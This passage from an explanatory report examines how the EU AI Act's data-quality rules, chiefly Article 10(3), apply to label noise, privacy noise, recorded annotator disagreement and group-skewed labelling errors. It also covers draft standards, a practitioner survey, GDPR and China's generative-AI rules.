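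Fixing BIRD's answer key and rechecking rejected maths answers both made models more accurate, so the original errors did not provide useful regularisation.

Even the evidence that models tolerate mistaken rewards is narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and memorised test problems cast doubt on many of the scores. Models from other families may tolerate fewer errors, as the Llama model tested by Lv and colleagues did.

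In Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs, random rewards made responses more varied. They suggest combining random and true rewards so that a model keeps exploring new solutions, but whether this helps remains open. A fair test would compare the mixture with true rewards alone for the same number of steps, in several model families and on problems written after the models' training data was collected. It should also include a standard method of keeping responses varied, since that might provide the same benefit without mistaken rewards.

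## What the law asks of training data

Article 10(3) of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for the data that providers of some AI systems use. The European Commission's *Article 10* reproduces the text with the latest amendments. The rule covers training data, test data, and the validation data that developers use to choose settings or decide when to stop training. The data must be relevant to the system's purpose and represent well enough the people and situations the system will deal with. Judged against that purpose, the data must also be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete".

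Recital 67, in the preamble to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), applies the rule in Article 10(3) to data sets "including the labels", although the article itself does not mention labels. Recitals create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Article 10(2) also lists annotation and labelling among the steps that need proper management, so a wrong label can count as an error.

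The rule appears to conflict with methods that add noise on purpose. Whether it does depends on the qualifier "to the best extent possible", which the Commission's non-binding summary leaves out, and on what counts as an error, which the Act does not define.

### How the wording changed

The Commission's 2021 proposal required, without qualification, that data sets be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) called these goals unrealistic and incompatible with basic statistical concepts in machine learning.

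In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, inserted "to the best extent possible". In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed instead that data, including the labels, be "appropriately vetted for errors", as the law firm Baker Botts noted in *Preparing for the EU AI Act*. The final text combines the Council's qualifier with Parliament's "sufficiently representative" and moves the mention of labels to the recital.

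Under Parliament's test, a provider who had checked the data carefully would have passed even if some errors remained. The final test applies to the data rather than the checking process, so a provider who knowingly leaves in an easily corrected error has probably not met it, however careful the search was.

### Who has to comply, and when

Article 10 applies to the provider of a high-risk system, meaning whoever puts it on the market or into service, even if someone else developed it. High-risk systems include those for certain sensitive uses, such as in hiring, education and law enforcement, and those used as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices.

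General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, are not subject to Article 10 as such. Their providers have separate duties, including publishing a summary of the training content (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025, *PETLP*). The Act also exempts systems that serve only scientific research. Most of the experiments on pretraining, preferences and reinforcement learning would therefore fall outside the rule.

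A company that builds a CV-screening tool on another firm's language model is still the provider of a high-risk system. It controls its own fine-tuning data but may know little about the pretraining data. The Act requires a written agreement under which the model's supplier gives the company the information and technical access it needs to comply. It is unsettled how far the duty to remove errors extends to pretraining data.

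These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

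The amendment left Article 10(3) unchanged. It adjusted cross-references in paragraphs 1 and 6 and deleted paragraph 5, which had allowed providers to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a gives that permission and extends it to other developers and users of AI.

The data rule may become narrower for some products. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where providers can skip parts of Articles 9 to 15 because product law already gives equal protection. Machinery has moved to its own regulation, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements there.

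### Resilience to errors in use

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. This applies to a system in operation, such as one that receives a blurred scan or a form with the wrong date. Robustness to wrong training labels is a different property, and a model can have either one without the other, so the Act's robustness requirement does not by itself justify a provider's use of noisy training data.

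Article 15 also requires resilience against attackers, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

Article 15 gives some support for adding noise to inputs. A provider who expects blurred scans can train on artificially blurred copies with correct labels, which is the kind of technical measure the article calls for. This support does not extend to wrong labels that stay fixed during training. Sanyal and colleagues proved that fitting randomly mislabelled data exactly can make a classifier easier to attack, so Article 15 is a further reason to remove such labels.

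### Noise added during training

Label smoothing and fresh label noise change the targets used in training but not the stored labels. Because Article 10(3) applies to data sets, a provider who stores correct labels and smooths them in the loss does not appear to violate it. The same applies to random crops and noise on word embeddings.

A provider might instead save the altered version, with 0.9 "cat" and 0.1 "dog" in place of every "cat". These numbers are arguably not errors, since they are meant to train the model, not to record what the photo shows. But an auditor who opens the file cannot tell whether the 0.1 came from a smoothing rule or from an annotator who saw a dog. Providers can avoid this by keeping the original labels and documenting the smoothing as a design choice under Article 10(2).

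Wrong labels that a provider adds on purpose and leaves in the data are much harder to defend. The provider could have left them out, so the only remaining argument is that they serve the system's purpose. Slightly corrupted captions improved image generators in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but adding fresh noise to the numerical form of the captions improved them more. Even there, a provider would have had a better option that kept the captions correct.

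Smoothing raises a separate concern under Article 15, because it can make a classifier's mistakes harder to detect. Providers must declare their system's accuracy and the metrics behind it, but the article does not mention calibration or abstention. A CV-screening tool that refers doubtful applications to a person could reach its declared accuracy and still assign high confidence to many of the applications it gets wrong. Providers of such tools should test how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even though Article 15 does not specifically require it.

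### Noise stored for privacy

Some organisations add noise to personal data so that nobody can learn much about any one person from it. The usual standard is differential privacy. A random procedure M satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set of outputs S,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(D′) in S)

The smaller ε is, the less the output depends on any one person. For a yes-or-no label, one way to meet this standard is to flip each label with probability

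1 / (1 + exp(ε))

An ε of 1.39 gives a flip probability of 20%, and an ε of 3 gives about 5%. The stored data then contain fixed symmetric noise, which appears to be what Article 10(3) forbids.

Oh and colleagues argue that the rule is compatible with privacy noise. They read "to the best extent possible" as a standard of reasonableness, and they apply the rule to the statistical properties of the whole data set, which well-chosen noise largely preserves. They add that privacy noise serves the data protection principle of using no more personal data than necessary. Under this reading, the provider must document the method and the value of ε, and show by testing that the noise causes neither prohibited bias nor an unacceptable loss of accuracy.

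Recital 67 supports their conclusion more directly than any of these arguments. Under the recital, the requirement for complete and error-free data should not affect the use of privacy-preserving techniques in development and testing. This exception covers only privacy, though, so a strict reader could infer that noise added for other reasons, such as regularisation, is not protected.

Oh and colleagues describe privacy noise as unbiased, which is true when the noise is random numbers with a mean of zero. But randomly flipping binary labels pulls each label's share of the data towards one half. If 10% of one group and 30% of another have defaulted on a loan, randomly flipping 20% of the labels changes the recorded default rates to 26% and 38%, which shrinks the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 12.

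A provider who knows the flip rate can correct for this on average, but the correction is less reliable for small groups. With 20% flips, the corrected share is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points for a group of 10,000 people and about 7 percentage points for a group of 100. Testing therefore has to cover each group separately. The provider can instead add the noise to the model's updates during training, which leaves the stored records correct.

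### Mistakes left in the data

Accidental mistakes are errors however the law is read, so the only question is how hard a provider must work to remove them. Kretschmer and colleagues point out that telling whether data are free of errors requires a good understanding of the truth. A later biopsy may show whether a scan labelled "tumour" was labelled correctly, but there may be nothing to check against when a job applicant is labelled "suitable".

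"Possible" is a stricter word than "reasonable". Taken literally, it would require a provider to keep checking its data for as long as another round might find an error. Under Oh and colleagues' reading, the provider could stop once the remaining errors no longer matter for the system's purpose. No court has yet had to choose between these readings.

The experiments give little support for leaving known mistakes in the data as a form of regularisation. Deleting the mislabelled examples from Khan and Misri's text data would have barely reduced accuracy, while keeping them did harm. Zhu and Kang's models all improved when trained on corrected database questions.

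Evidence that a model tolerates errors is more useful for deciding when to stop looking for them. Suppose repeated checks have reduced the estimated error rate to 1%. The provider could copy the data, add similar mistakes to another 1% of it, retrain, and measure the change for each group the system will affect. If no group's results get noticeably worse, the remaining errors probably matter little. This is reasonable evidence under Oh and colleagues' reading, but it does not justify ignoring a mistake that somebody has already found.

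### Recorded disagreement

Whether a minority label is an error depends on what the label is supposed to record. Article 10(2) requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", so they have to decide this in advance.

A system that marks school essays might be trained on essays that five examiners have each graded, and one essay might get four Bs and a C. If the label stands for the range of grades that qualified examiners would give, all five grades are correct, and replacing them with a single B would discard information and could make the data less representative. If the label stands for the official grade under a fixed marking scheme, the C may well be a mistake, and somebody should check it.

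When a label concerns a fact, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, a provider can train on doctors' split votes but should not treat a model's agreement with those votes as proof of a correct diagnosis. The same distinction applies to preference data, where a label may record either a judgement about quality or a user's own taste.

Article 15 is a further reason to keep the individual labels. A system that recognises ambiguous essays can refer them to an examiner, which is one way to make it resilient to unclear inputs.

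### Errors in test data

Article 10(3) sets the same standard for test data as for training data, but errors in test data are even harder to justify because they cannot act as regularisation. They also distort the accuracy figure that Article 15 requires the provider to declare. If the training and test data share a mistake, the provider may declare a higher accuracy than the system achieves in use.

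Article 10(6) also makes test data the minimum that the quality rules cover, since they apply to it even when a high-risk system does not involve training a model. A provider with a limited budget for expert checking should therefore start with the test set.

Recital 67 also protects the use of privacy techniques in testing, but techniques that add noise to the test labels lower the measured accuracy. The provider would have to correct for the noise before declaring an accuracy figure, or test on a small set of accurate records under tight access controls.

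### Errors that fall on one group

Kretschmer and colleagues want regulators to distinguish errors that bias a model's results from errors that only make them more variable. Their example of bias is usage data collected only at certain hours, which leaves out everyone who is offline then, and their example of added variability is random lens flare in photos. They consider avoiding bias crucial in applications such as credit scoring. Errors that only add variability matter most where the margin for inaccuracy is small, as in self-driving cars, and much less where a system makes recommendations to a person.

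This is close to the distinction between systematic and symmetric noise, and the experiments support it. A small rate of systematic error can do serious harm if it affects one group. Suppose a company trains a hiring system on 10,000 past applicants, of whom half in every group were suitable:

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong labels | 270 | 230 |
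| Truly suitable | 50% | 50% |
| Labelled suitable | 50% | 27% |

In the larger group, the mistakes go equally in both directions and cancel out. In the smaller group, managers made only one kind of mistake, marking suitable people as unsuitable. The overall error rate is only 5%, but a model that learns the share of each group marked suitable will rate the smaller group's applicants as about half as likely to be suitable as the larger group's. If 5% of the labels were flipped at random instead, that share would stay at 50% in both groups.

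Average accuracy gives little warning of the 230 mistakes because they affect only 2.3% of applicants. If the test data came from the same managers, a model that repeats the mistakes will score higher for doing so. This is the strongest argument for a strict legal duty, because the provider's own performance figures may give it no reason to look for the mistakes.

The Act partly reflects this distinction. It qualifies the general duty to remove errors, and Article 10(2) separately requires providers to look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. To find the problem in the example, the company would need to know each applicant's group. Article 4a allows it to process sensitive data for this purpose only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.

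Kretschmer and colleagues also warn that a duty to use only perfect data would discourage investment, and that data go out of date as the world changes. They prefer liability, under which a firm that breaks the law must know what data it used and how to retrain the system to fix the problem. They were criticizing the 2021 wording, and the qualifiers in the final text address much of their criticism. Liability alone would also do little for the rejected applicants in the example, who have no way of knowing that the labels were wrong.

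### What practitioners check

A survey gives some idea of how far current practice is from these duties. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, analysed answers from 185 people in 24 EU countries who work on machine-learning products, in roles from labelling to management. They began recruiting in November 2024 through professional contacts and online groups, and asked people to pass the survey on. Respondents could choose several answers to most questions:

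| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| *What they do* | |
| Fill in missing values | 66% |
| Align data with the project's goals | 54% |
| Verify accuracy and reliability | 50% |
| *Problems they face* | |
| Missing critical values | 43% |
| Lack of documentation | 41% |
| Privacy issues | 37% |
| Incorrect values | 33% |
| Biased data | 30% |

Only half of those surveyed verify accuracy, and the survey's examples of verification were checks on number ranges and formats. These checks would catch an applicant's age entered as 340, but not a suitable applicant labelled as unsuitable. Respondents also said that checking all their data for errors takes a lot of resources, so teams often check only part of it.

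The most common reason for dealing with data problems was their effect on model performance, which 68% chose. That gives people good reason to fix errors that lower average accuracy, but little reason to fix errors like those in the hiring example.

Respondents who took steps towards fair representation were also more likely to report biased data (correlation 0.58). Wang and colleagues reasonably warn against concluding that the steps don't work, since teams probably take them after noticing a problem.

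Working with lawyers seems to make practitioners more familiar with the rules on personal data. Among those asked, practitioners who worked with a legal team were familiar with 3.8 aspects of the rules on average, compared with 1.9 for the rest. Contact with lawyers may not have caused the difference, because heavily regulated companies may both employ more lawyers and train their staff better.

The survey cannot show how many companies would comply with Article 10. The sample was not random, almost 30% of respondents came from organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and many of the systems may not be high-risk. The researchers also avoided asking about compliance directly, so that people would answer honestly.

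### The draft standard

Providers will look to technical standards for what "free of errors" means in practice. If the EU formally recognises a standard under the Act, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the rules it covers. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is drafting the standard for data, prEN 18284.

The draft defines metrics and methods for assessing how representative, relevant, complete and correct a data set is, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. James Davenport, who leads the working group, outlined the June 2025 version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). That version treats annotations separately from raw data, with sections on poisoned annotations and on removing bias from them. It also covers keeping test data independent of training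 data.

It makes sense to treat annotations separately, since a correct photo can have a wrong label. If the standard counts every departure from the majority label as an error, providers will have a reason to delete labels that reflect honest disagreement. If it uses only an average error rate, the hiring data above would pass as 95% correct. A better measure would report errors by group and type, and compare labels with what the provider says they represent.

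Some of the Act's wording may be too vague to standardise. Davenport said that the group was leaving out the paragraph on sensitive data, partly because it did not know how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". The phrase "to the best extent possible" is similarly hard to standardise.

Work on the standard began in September 2024 and is still listed as a project, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN. A related standard on quality management is further along, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it as EN 18286:2026. In late 2025 the committee adopted a new timetable that strictly limits the time for resolving comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Any stakeholder in a participating country can comment on a draft during its public enquiry, even without belonging to the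 national standards body.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called on the Commission in November to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Data protection law and China's rules

Since 2018, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has required personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and people can demand corrections. This duty applies to personal data in any AI system, while Article 10 applies only to high-risk systems. However, the GDPR does not cover errors in non-personal data, such as mislabelled animal photos.

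The two laws treat errors differently. A record that wrongly says a woman defaulted on a loan is inaccurate about her, and she can have it corrected even if the error has no measurable effect on a model trained on a million records. Wang and colleagues note that the law requires accuracy that is sufficient in context, while engineers usually pursue as much precision as they can measure.

The UK has kept a version of the same principle. In 2024 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, consulted on how to apply it to generative AI and took the view that the accuracy a model needs depends on its purpose, much like the AI Act's "in view of the intended purpose". For example, a model that helps game designers invent storylines does not necessarily need accurate outputs, but one that summarises customer complaints does. The regulator also expected developers to consider how the accuracy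 of training data affects those outputs.

China softened its rules on generative AI just as the EU softened Article 10. The April 2023 draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version, which took effect that August, requires them to take effective measures to improve the data's truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. It is more specific than the AI Act about labelling, requiring providers to write clear annotation rules, train their annotators, assess annotation quality, and check a sample for accuracy.

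Spot checks of this kind can catch scattered slips, but a checker who follows mistaken annotation rules will approve the same mistakes.

Chinese experts also led the work on ISO/IEC 5259-4, an international standard for managing training data quality, including annotation. European bodies have adopted it, and more than 30 European countries will use it as a technical reference when assessing AI compliance, Yicai reported in *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026), citing China's National Data Administration. Adoption as a European standard does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, so providers in the EU will still need prEN 18284 or an equivalent.
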